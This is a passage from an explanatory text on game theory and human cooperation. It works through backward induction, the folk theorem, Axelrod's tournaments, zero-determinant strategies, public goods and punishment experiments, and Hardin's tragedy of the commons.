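Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Skyrms observes, but only if the players do not know which meeting will be their last. If they do know, an argument called *backward induction* leads them to defect in every round, however many there are.

### A known last round

Suppose Ann and Ben will play exactly ten rounds with the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), and both know it. Nothing comes after round 10, so they play it like a single game and both defect. In round 9, they know they will both defect in round 10 whatever they do now. Cooperating can't earn a later reward and defecting can't bring a later punishment, so both defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Each earns 10 in total, but would have earned 30 if both had always cooperated.

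In the single game, Ann needed to know only her own payoffs, but here she also needs to know how Ben reasons and what he expects of her. She defects in round 9 because she is sure that Ben will be rational in round 10. To defect in round 8, she must also be sure that Ben expects her to be rational in round 10, and each earlier round adds another layer of expectations about expectations. Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Backward induction assumes common knowledge of the number of rounds and of both players' rationality.

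It also assumes that the players keep this confidence whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if Ann and Ben have both cooperated in every round of a long series, Ann must still be certain that Ben will defect in the next. Some philosophers think the assumptions are self-defeating, because Ann might gain if cooperating early on made Ben doubt that she is rational.

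Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt about whether the other player is an ordinary rational player can be enough to restore cooperation. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ann can play only *tit for tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. In fact she is free to choose. If she ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, Ben learns that she is an ordinary rational player, and both defect for the rest of the game. She therefore does better to imitate tit for tat while many rounds remain. Ben then has a reason to cooperate too, since Ann will answer a defection with a defection whichever kind of player she is. Near the end, however, she gains more by exploiting Ben one last time than by keeping her reputation.

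The maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs and a doubt of 10 per cent, the formula of Kreps and colleagues limits defection to the last 63 rounds, unless the players have settled on an equilibrium that they could both improve on. In a game of a thousand rounds, they would cooperate in at least the first 937. They may cooperate for much longer, since the proof gives only a loose limit.

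Even if Ben knows that Ann is rational, she will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. He will act as if deceived because he benefits too. Not every doubt makes cooperation possible, however. If only Ben wonders whether his partner simply enjoys joint cooperation, both still defect throughout, but if each wonders this about the other, cooperation becomes possible, though not guaranteed. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

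Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well. Alchian and Williams's late run of cooperation at RAND, which broke down only at the end, also fits the model. But this pattern alone doesn't show that people are protecting a reputation, because players who like to cooperate with cooperators, or who think only a few rounds ahead, could produce it too.

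### An uncertain end

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it cannot be used if no round is certain to be the last. Suppose that after each round, Ann and Ben play another with probability δ. δ can also be a *discount factor*, the weight a player gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A player who is sure to continue but cares less about later payoffs faces the same calculation as one who cares equally about all payoffs but may not play again.

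Let both players use the strategy from Nash's reply to Flood and Dresher, *permanent retaliation* (often called Grim), in which a single defection ends cooperation for ever. If Ann always cooperates, she expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because Ben never cooperates again and her best reply is to defect as well. She expects

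5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). Ann gains T − R once by defecting and loses R − P in every later round, so there must be enough later rounds for the losses to offset the gain. The threat is credible because, once both players expect permanent defection, neither can do better by cooperating.

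Tit for tat needs more patience because it allows a defector to make amends. If Ann defects once and then cooperates again, she gets 5 and then 0, after which both cooperate. If she had not defected, she would have had 3 in each of those two rounds. She therefore gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, and is deterred only if 3δ ≥ 2. The threshold is (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. (Tit for tat must also deter her from defecting for ever, but with these payoffs that requires only a δ of 1/2.)

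With the same payoffs, tit for tat's threat has a weakness. Suppose Ann has just defected by accident. If Ben retaliates and both then follow tit for tat, he gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If he forgives her, he gets 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 2/3. So when the players are patient enough for tit for tat to deter defection, Ben would rather not carry out the punishment.

People in real relationships probably don't know enough about the future to apply backward induction, even though everybody dies eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who are sure that they will never make a trillion transactions. According to the backward-induction argument, if they would defect in the trillionth, they should defect in the one before, and so on back to today. But to reason this way from the actual probabilities, both would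 have to know today how likely they were to continue after every future transaction. They could then work out the exact transaction at which the future became too short to sustain cooperation. Each would also have to know that the other had done the same calculation.

### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation can support many outcomes besides steady cooperation. According to the *folk theorem*, if the players are patient enough, they can achieve in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play produces and that gives each player more than P, the amount either can secure by always defecting. The equilibrium uses only threats that the players would be willing to carry out.

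Suppose that, in every three rounds, Ann and Ben cooperate twice and then Ann alone defects. Ann averages 3⅔ a round and Ben averages 2. If each threatens to defect permanently if the other breaks the pattern, this is an equilibrium for patient players. Ben does worse than under steady cooperation, but if he refused to be exploited every third round, Ann would defect permanently and his average would be close to 1. A pattern that favours Ben to the same degree is also an equilibrium. Constant defection is an equilibrium for any δ, because nobody gains by cooperating alone with someone who always defects.

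The theorem therefore explains how selfish people *could* cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements, but it doesn't predict that they will.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for good ways to play by inviting researchers who had studied the game to submit computer programs for a tournament. Fourteen programs entered, and each played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The program with the most points won. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first, averaging 504 points a match. Two players would have earned 600 points each by always cooperating and 200 each by always defecting.

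*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament with 62 entrants, all of whom could study the results of the first. This time they didn't know how long the matches would be. Axelrod drew five lengths at random, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often. It won by doing fairly well against almost everybody. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, and other players can easily understand it. The first property had the clearest effect. In the first tournament, the eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

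The order within those eight was more accidental. They all cooperated with one another, so their scores differed mainly because of how they did against two other programs. Tit for tat scored 597 against each of these, while the eighth-placed entry scored 307 and 194. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) used the original scores to work out what would have happened under other rules. They divided the programs into three groups of five, in every possible way, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and the program that originally came second won 30 per cent. When only the top eight programs played one another, tit for tat tied for last place.

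The second result has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times, since some entries make random choices. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. Axelrod's single run could therefore easily have produced a different winner. Tit for tat usually stayed in first place when one new program was added, but it fell out of the top sixteen when Knight and colleagues added 209. The winner was a program trained by a computerised search for good strategies. That result also depends on the field, because its designers had trained the program against many of the same opponents.

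The original field suited tit for tat. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won before, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it, so the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average. Entrants can also create a helpful field deliberately by submitting many programs that recognise a favoured program by its opening moves, let it exploit them and defect against all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a team from the University of Southampton won a 2004 tournament this way, after submitting more than half of the 223 entries.

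Axelrod also let the programs evolve, so that those with higher scores became more common in each generation. After a thousand generations, Tit for tat was the most common. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) traced this result to the limited set of strategies in the simulation. Constant defection was not an equilibrium among them, although it is the only equilibrium outcome when the length of the game is fixed and known. In simulations that kept this equilibrium, cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

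### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs never made a move by mistake. Real players sometimes press the wrong button or misread the other's move, and tit for tat works badly when this happens. In the following match, both players use tit for tat, and Ann defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| **2** | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
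| **3** | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| **4** | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| **5** | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

When two players each copy the other's last move, a mistake during cooperation makes them take turns defecting until someone makes another mistake. That second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to joint defection. However rare mistakes are, each player averages 2.25 a round over a very long match, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

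*Generous tit for tat* sometimes cooperates after a defection. It must forgive often enough to end a feud without inviting exploitation. Suppose Ben forgives a defection with probability *q*. If Ann defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gains 2 and then, with probability 1 − *q*, loses 3. For patient players, defecting doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so Ben can safely forgive up to a third of defections. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, but its own formula gives a third.) If both players forgive at that rate, a feud ends after two retaliations on average.

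*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it and Ann defects by mistake. She gets 5 and defects again, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both now get 1, so both switch, and they cooperate again two rounds after the mistake. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, since after one accidental defection it keeps defecting and getting 5. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every other round. The defector then alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3, which under the standard payoffs equals the payoff from steady mutual cooperation.

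The biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which players made mistakes and more successful strategies spread. In 1992 they allowed only strategies that react to the other player's last move. Most populations ended in constant defection. But when one of the initial strategies was very close to tit for tat, it survived in small numbers until the defectors had run out of cooperators to exploit, and then it displaced the defectors. Generous tit for tat then replaced it. In 1993 they let strategies also depend on the player's own last move, and 90 per cent of the runs reached steady cooperation, more than nine-tenths of them with a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy exploits unconditional cooperators, which keeps their numbers down. Tit for tat lets them multiply, and the population becomes vulnerable to defectors again.

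These findings depend on which strategies the simulation allows, just as Axelrod's did. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) studied a related game in which players take turns transferring any part of an endowment, and each transfer is doubled. With a narrow set of strategies, cooperation evolved and lasted. It never lasted when players could also be "ambiguous reciprocators", who give back more than they receive from a stingy partner and less than they receive from a generous one. Playing 1,000 rounds with each partner instead of 100 made little or no difference. This is a problem for the view, which Binmore partly shares, that people cooperate with strangers because repeated dealings have taught them to. In these models, cooperation evolved much more reliably when groups also competed with one another.

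### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player can control the relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. They considered strategies that depend only on the previous round, so four probabilities describe each one. For some choices of these probabilities, the two average payoffs lie on a fixed straight line, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson called these *zero-determinant strategies*, after a step in the proof. Tit for tat is one of them, and it makes the two players' average payoffs equal.

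Other lines are less fair. Suppose Ann uses these probabilities:

| Ann's payoff in the last round | Chance that she cooperates now |
|---|---|
| **3 (both cooperated)** | 7/8 |
| **0 (only Ann cooperated)** | 7/16 |
| **5 (only Ann defected)** | 3/8 |
| **1 (both defected)** | 0 |

Ann's average payoff will then exceed 1 by twice as much as Ben's does. If Ben always cooperates, she gets either 3 or 5 in each round. The share of rounds in which she cooperates, *x*, must satisfy *x* = (7/8)*x* + (3/8)(1 − *x*), so *x* is 3/4. Ann averages (3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 5), or 3.5, and Ben averages 3/4 × 3, or 2.25. Her average is 2.5 above the punishment payoff of 1, and his is 1.25 above it. If Ben always defects, they end up with 1 each.

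If Ben cares only about his own payoff and takes Ann's strategy as fixed, he should therefore always cooperate, even though Ann then gets more than he does. He can resist only by accepting a lower payoff in the hope that she will change her strategy. With other probabilities, Ann can fix Ben's average payoff at 2 whatever he does.

Extortion works badly in a population because extorters also meet each other. Each then tries to keep its payoff twice as far above 1 as the other's, and both can succeed only if both get exactly 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolving populations and found that extorters did well in very small ones but almost disappeared once there were more than ten players. Extorters could still help cooperation begin. When players could choose only constant defection or win-stay, lose-shift, defectors prevailed,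 but adding extorters allowed win-stay, lose-shift to prevail in populations of more than fifty.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied *generous* zero-determinant strategies, whose user loses more than the opponent when payoffs fall below those of mutual cooperation. One of these came first in a tournament of nineteen strategies, while an extorter came second from last despite winning more individual matches than all but one of the others. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous one again came first, and tit for tat came fourth.

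### What people do when the end is uncertain

In early experiments, a higher chance of future rounds seemed to increase cooperation only modestly. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent as the chance of another round rose from about 10 to 90 per cent. Their participants played only one repeated game under each condition, against a programmed opponent, so they had little opportunity to learn.

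*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined 15 later experiments, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Most played many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the estimated percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game, for payoffs in which greed and fear are each half as large as the gain from joint cooperation.

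| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10.5%** | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| **50%** | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| **89.5%** | 62 | 69 | 81 |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, but experienced players respond strongly, having learned to defect when few more rounds are likely and to cooperate when many are. A separate experiment, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of uncertain length with fixed-length games of the same average length, and people cooperated significantly more when the end was uncertain. So people respond to uncertainty about the end as well as to the number of rounds they expect.

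The threshold for permanent retaliation predicts only part of this behaviour. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14 per cent did where it could not. But cooperation also fell as fear (P − S) rose, and the threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), does not include S. S matters only to a player who isn't sure the other will start by cooperating, as in the stag hunt.

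Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore treat the repeated game as a choice between permanent retaliation and constant defection. With the standard payoffs, if Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to choose either, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when δ is above 0.6. The minimum confidence she needs that he will cooperate falls as δ rises, from complete certainty at 0.5 to 50 per cent at 0.6, 20 per cent at 0.75 and about 6 per cent at 0.9.

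The confidence players need in their partner is a better guide to behaviour, and cooperation was common only when they needed little. Where cooperating was risk-dominant, 56 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game, compared with 16 per cent where it was not. But cooperation rates also varied widely among versions of the game where cooperating was risk-dominant. In three such versions with an 87.5 per cent chance of another round, the rate was 86 per cent in one, and 30 and 35 per cent in the two that required much more confidence.

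People also revised their expectations from game to game. If their previous partner had started by cooperating, they were 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game, usually with a different partner, by cooperating. They were also 6 points more likely to do so after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5, even though the chance of another round had not changed. A few early encounters may therefore cause two groups that start with similar beliefs to diverge.

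Constant defection, permanent retaliation and tit for tat accounted for most of the strategies people used in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette had estimates. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did so well in Nowak and Sigmund's second set of simulations, was never common. That may be partly because players in these experiments learned exactly what their partners had done and every choice was carried out correctly, which made a strategy for recovering from mistakes less useful.

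## Repetition and punishment in groups

Two players can sustain cooperation by answering each other's defections. The ten neighbours could try the same with their shared project, where each contribution costs 10 and is worth 3 to everyone. Suppose that after each round they play another with probability δ, and each neighbour contributes only if all ten have contributed in every earlier round. A neighbour who keeps to this rule gets 20 a round. One who breaks it gets 27 once and nothing afterwards, because everybody then stops contributing. Keeping to the rule is at least as good as breaking it when 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 27, or δ ≥ 7/27, which is about 0.26. Ann and Ben needed a δ of at least 1/2 with the standard payoffs, so on this test cooperation should be easier for the ten neighbours.

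### One mistake among ten

The calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose a player who means to contribute fails to do so 5 per cent of the time. Two players both contribute in 90 per cent of rounds, and their first error comes after about 10 rounds on average. Ten players all contribute in only 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, of rounds, and their first error comes after about 2.5. Under the neighbours' rule, that error ends cooperation for good. However long the game lasts, each of the ten can expect to earn only about 47 in total, less than they would earn from three rounds of full cooperation.

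The neighbours could tolerate one missing contribution in each round and stop contributing only after a round with two missing. At the same error rate, cooperation would then last almost twelve rounds on average. But the rarer mistakes are, the safer it becomes for one neighbour never to contribute. If there are no mistakes, that neighbour gets 27 in every round while the others get 17.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found a similar conflict in 1988, when they modelled the evolution of reciprocity in groups whose members cooperate if enough of the others did so in the previous round. Tolerant rules let defectors prosper, while strict rules keep defectors out once most people follow them but have great difficulty spreading when few do. If a tenth of the population are reciprocators, nine randomly chosen partners are all reciprocators one time in a billion, compared with one time in ten for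 a single partner. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

Reciprocators meet each other more often when groups consist of relatives. According to *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016), a rule that requires only a small fraction of the group to cooperate can spread with modest relatedness, but one that requires nearly everyone to cooperate needs close relatedness.

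People also cooperate less in larger groups even when the threshold for δ stays the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, had people play repeated games of uncertain length in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Payoffs depended on the proportion of the other players who cooperated. In one version, joint cooperation paid 14, joint defection 10, defecting alone 18 and cooperating alone 6, whatever the size of the group. Cooperation still fell as the groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to greater uncertainty about the other players, which also makes a stag hunt riskier with more hunters. The effect is less consistent in public goods games with a fixed number of rounds, and in some of the experiments they review, people in larger groups gave more.

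### Why contributions fall

In a typical experiment with the public goods game, four people play about ten rounds together, and each gets 20 coins a round. Contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so every coin contributed returns 0.4 coins to each member. Backward induction implies that selfish players should give nothing. In practice, people usually start by giving about half their coins and then give less and less. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) cites a comparison of 237 games in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round.

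One explanation for falling contributions is that many people are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if enough others do. A single free rider can lead all of them to give less. Suppose three conditional cooperators each give 12 coins in round 1 and afterwards match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. The fourth member never gives anything. Each conditional cooperator sees the others give 12, 12 and 0, and so gives 8 in round 2. Their contributions keep falling by a third each round, though none of the three wants to exploit anybody. When experimenters ask people how much they would give depending on what others give, about half say they would give more if the others did, and between a fifth and a third say they would give nothing.

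The rival explanation is that players are confused. They want to earn as much as they can, wrongly believe that contributing will help, and stop as they learn that it doesn't. Most experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because after each round the players see both the others' contributions and their own earnings.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the effect of seeing contributions from the effect of seeing earnings. They had 616 participants at the University of Lausanne play nine rounds in groups of four. Some groups saw only what their members had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Contributions fell 1.5 percentage points a round faster in groups that saw both than in groups that saw only contributions, even though anyone who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions. Contributions fell from 49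 to 18 per cent of the endowment in groups that saw only earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent in groups that saw only contributions. The decline in groups that saw only contributions was not significantly faster than in groups that saw neither.

The participants also played a round with computers that chose at random, so a contribution could not help anyone. Even so, 82 per cent contributed. When asked later whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should consider what the others contribute, 53 per cent said yes and 25 per cent correctly said no. These figures are close to the usual proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders, and the researchers suspect that many supposed conditional cooperators have misunderstood the game.

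This is strong evidence that confusion matters, but it doesn't rule out conditional cooperation. The estimated effect of seeing others' contributions was imprecise, and the data are compatible with contributions falling up to 2.2 points a round faster than with no information. Seeing earnings may also cause resentment as well as correct a misunderstanding. A player who knows that the others gave little may not realise how much this cost her until she sees the figure, and may then give less because she resents it. Of those asked, 54 per cent said they had mainly wanted to make money for themselves, but 40 per cent said they had wanted equal outcomes or the best result for the group.

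In earlier work, James Andreoni found that about half of initial giving was deliberate, but Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey concluded that altruism played little part once they allowed for errors (both discussed in Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*).

An experiment in Honduras by Papamichalis and colleagues shows that a decline in average contributions can hide groups that keep cooperating. In 134 villages, 2,591 people played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five and earned between two and six days' typical income. Players soon settled into giving either a lot or a little and seldom switched, much as Rapoport and Chammah's pairs locked into mutual cooperation or defection. A group was very likely to end with high contributions if about 60 per cent of its members gave more than average in the first few rounds.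 When the other members changed how much they gave in one round, a player's contribution changed by almost the same amount in the next.

Conditional cooperation predicts this pattern. However, a player earns more when others give more, and a confused player might conclude that contributing pays. The study also found that villagers with more friends gave more, while household wealth made no clear difference. The researchers did not assign friendships at random, so the result does not show that having more friends makes people cooperate.

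### Borrowers in Sierra Leone

Neither explanation fits the pattern reported in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026), a study of 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone. A lender gave loans to groups of about five people, who repaid them together every month. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future loans. This is a threshold game rather than a social dilemma in Dawes's strict sense, because even a selfish member should pay if doing so will preserve the group's access to loans. But each member gains by paying less than their share if the others make up the difference.

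The data cover 47,931 payments by 1,589 groups over five years. The proportion of the money owed that groups paid on time fell during each loan. Among groups that took another loan, it fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, then jumped by about 4 points at the start of the next loan, with largely the same members and rules. After each restart, the proportion fell faster than before.

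A new loan restored cooperation, which should not have happened if borrowers had simply learned that cooperating didn't benefit them or that their partners were unreliable. Calculated selfishness doesn't explain the pattern well either, because a selfish borrower who planned to default should stop paying at once rather than repay most of the loan and lose access to credit anyway. Payments also often rose in the last months of a loan, whereas cooperation in laboratory games usually collapses at the end. Groups became slower to pay any amount, however small, so poverty was probably not the main cause.

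Sabin and colleagues conclude that people's motivation to cooperate wears off and that the lender's reminder of their responsibilities before each loan revives it. In interviews, members described one another as "relaxed" and "tired of paying", and in 91 per cent of the groups at least one member had at some point left others to cover a payment. But groups always received the reminder and the new money together, so the study cannot show how much of the recovery came from the reminder. It also does not show that tiredness explains a decline over nine rounds of a laboratory game, which may last less than an hour.

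William & Mary's *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time* reports that the researchers recommend periodic resets, building habits and making cooperation automatic where possible. Each restart's effect faded faster than the last, so automatic payments may be more promising than resets for a long-running scheme.

### Talking before choosing

Discussion raises cooperation in almost every experiment that Dawes reviewed, even though it should not help selfish players in a social dilemma, because promises do not change the payoffs. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee tried to find out why by giving their eight-person groups different opportunities to talk.

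| What the group did before choosing | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| **Did not talk** | 30% |
| **Talked for ten minutes about something else** | 32% |
| **Discussed the dilemma** | 72% |
| **Discussed it, then each said publicly what they would do** | 71% |

Ten minutes of getting acquainted made almost no difference to cooperation. Public promises did not raise cooperation above the level reached with discussion alone, probably because every participant promised to cooperate, including those who then defected.

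In two further experiments, only the experimenter spoke, delivering a 938-word sermon about group benefit, exploitation, whales and ethics. The sermon raised cooperation about as much as discussion had. Dawes concluded that people cooperate when they have thought about the moral side of the dilemma and have some reason to expect others to cooperate too. Discussion can supply both, and it may also correct the excessive pessimism about others that *Homo cooperans* found in nearly every country.

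The sermon is weaker evidence because it also made clear what the experimenter wanted. Dawes himself called these experiments "lousy simulations" of the dilemmas that face thousands or millions of people, who cannot all sit down and talk.

### Punishing free riders

A neighbour who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributors, while a fine can target the free rider alone. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added such fines to the public goods game. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. In a version published in 2002, each coin spent on punishment took three from its target, and nobody met the same person twice. Punishers therefore could not benefit if their targets contributed more in later rounds, so a selfish player would never punish.

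*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports that people punished free riders heavily, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Contributions usually declined when players could not punish. When punishment was possible, contributions rose towards the full endowment in groups that stayed together, and also rose among people who would never meet again.

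Punishment is costly, however. A free rider who withholds all 20 coins gains 12, so a punisher could deter this by spending five coins to take away 15. Together they lose 20 coins. If the free rider then starts giving 20 a round, the group's total earnings rise by 12 a round, so two rounds of these contributions make up for the loss.

Players also punish people who have done nothing to deserve it. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported running the experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous contributors as much as free riders. Some of this may have been revenge by people who had themselves been fined. In several places the punishment of generous contributors was severe enough to cancel the usual effect of punishment on cooperation. Such punishment was more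 common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating.

The rules of the game matter too. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. In all, 7,100 people played under 360 sets of conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was possible.

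In the main experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Since people gave so much without punishment, there may have been too little free riding for the extra contributions to cover the cost of punishment. The effect on earnings varied greatly across settings, from a gain of 43 per cent (0.56 to 0.80) to a loss of 44 per cent (0.78 to 0.44).

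The 43 per cent figure probably overstates what punishment can achieve. The researchers ran each of the main conditions only once and combined similar ones into 20 clusters. Chance tends to exaggerate the highest and lowest of 20 imprecise averages. In a second set of experiments, which tested each condition 8 to 12 times, the largest gain was 29 per cent and the largest loss again 44 per cent. The researchers attribute about 37 per cent of the variation in these later results to real differences between the conditions.

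Alsobay and colleagues then used the main experiments to train a statistical model and tested it on the second set. It predicted the results better than any of 53 academics and 500 laypeople. To find out which features mattered, they scrambled the model's information about one feature at a time and measured how much its error grew.

- Scrambling whether players could talk raised the error by 60 per cent, more than three times as much as any other feature. Punishment worked better when players could talk.
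- Scrambling whether the coins started in players' own accounts or in the common fund raised it by 18 per cent. Starting them in the fund made punishment work better if players could withdraw any amount, but worse if they had to leave everything or take everything.
- Scrambling the number of rounds raised it by 11.5 per cent. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk, so time alone does not ensure that better behaviour repays the cost.

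The amount a fine took from its target per coin the punisher spent hardly affected the model's predictions. This is surprising, since a more powerful fine should deter free riding at a lower cost. The researchers suggest that the social setting may matter more than the strength of the fine, but they acknowledge that the model may have failed to capture the effect of that strength.

### Who pays to punish

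If punishment makes free riders contribute, everyone in the group benefits, including members who did not punish anyone. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and the group faces a *second-order* free-rider problem, in which people contribute to the project but leave the punishing to others.

In the four-person game, suppose that spending five coins on punishment persuades a free rider to contribute 20 coins a round. Each of the other members then gains 8 coins a round. A member who stays in the group would profit from paying all five coins but would profit more if someone else paid, which makes this a volunteer's dilemma. If the groups change every round, the benefit goes entirely to strangers, and a selfish player should never punish. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but someone would have to pay for that too. The problem is smaller where punishment already works,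 because people who are willing to punish seldom need to. This helps explain how punishment can survive, but not how it begins.

Friendship can make collective-action problems worse. Sabin and Reed-Tsochas studied 5,487 repayments by loan groups in Sierra Leone in *Able but Unwilling to Enforce*. Closer ties among members improved repayment up to a point. Beyond that point, members were better able to punish one another but so unwilling to do it that repayment fell. Groups that had split into separate circles also did worse. Their members were more willing to punish people outside their own circle but could not do so effectively.

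A group can instead appoint someone to punish on its behalf, but this still uses resources. Dawes gives the example of a collective farm where part of each worker's output supports a police agent to stop workers from selling produce privately. The agent could otherwise have been farming. If enforcement uses more resources than the group gains from cooperation, its members are better off without it.

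Who chooses the enforcer also matters. Papamichalis and colleagues cite an experiment in Ugandan farming cooperatives, where groups that elected a monitor with the power to punish contributed more than groups whose monitor was picked at random. Many of the long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied also had monitors who answered to the members.

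## Shared local resources: Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's evidence

Until the mid-1980s, most theorists assumed that people who shared a pasture or fishery would ruin it unless a government controlled it or somebody owned it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The paper was mainly about population growth, but it used an example of cattle on a shared pasture, which Hardin borrowed from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

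### Hardin's herdsmen

Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. For centuries war, poaching and disease keep the herds small, but eventually there are as many cattle as the land can support. Each herdsman then asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, so "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Hardin thought the remedy for a pasture was private property or something like it. Nobody can fence the air or the sea, so he thought pollution required coercive laws or taxes.

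Dawes corrected the arithmetic in a footnote. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 but does total damage of 1, split equally so that each herdsman loses 0.1. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 1, so nobody is worse off. The situation is a dilemma only if the total damage from an extra animal is greater than its owner's gain.

In Dawes's example, a pasture supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, but with an eleventh bull each animal weighs only 900 pounds. The herdsman who adds the eleventh has two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds together, a gain of 800. The herd's total weight falls from 10,000 to 9,900 pounds, so someone who owned the whole pasture would not add the bull.

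Dawes's example stops at the eleventh bull. To extend it, suppose that each of ten herdsmen starts with one bull, and that every further bull takes another 100 pounds off each animal. The table shows how many pounds of cattle a herdsman ends up with.

| Others who add a bull | Keeps one bull | Adds a second |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| **4** | 600 | 1,000 |
| **7** | 300 | 400 |
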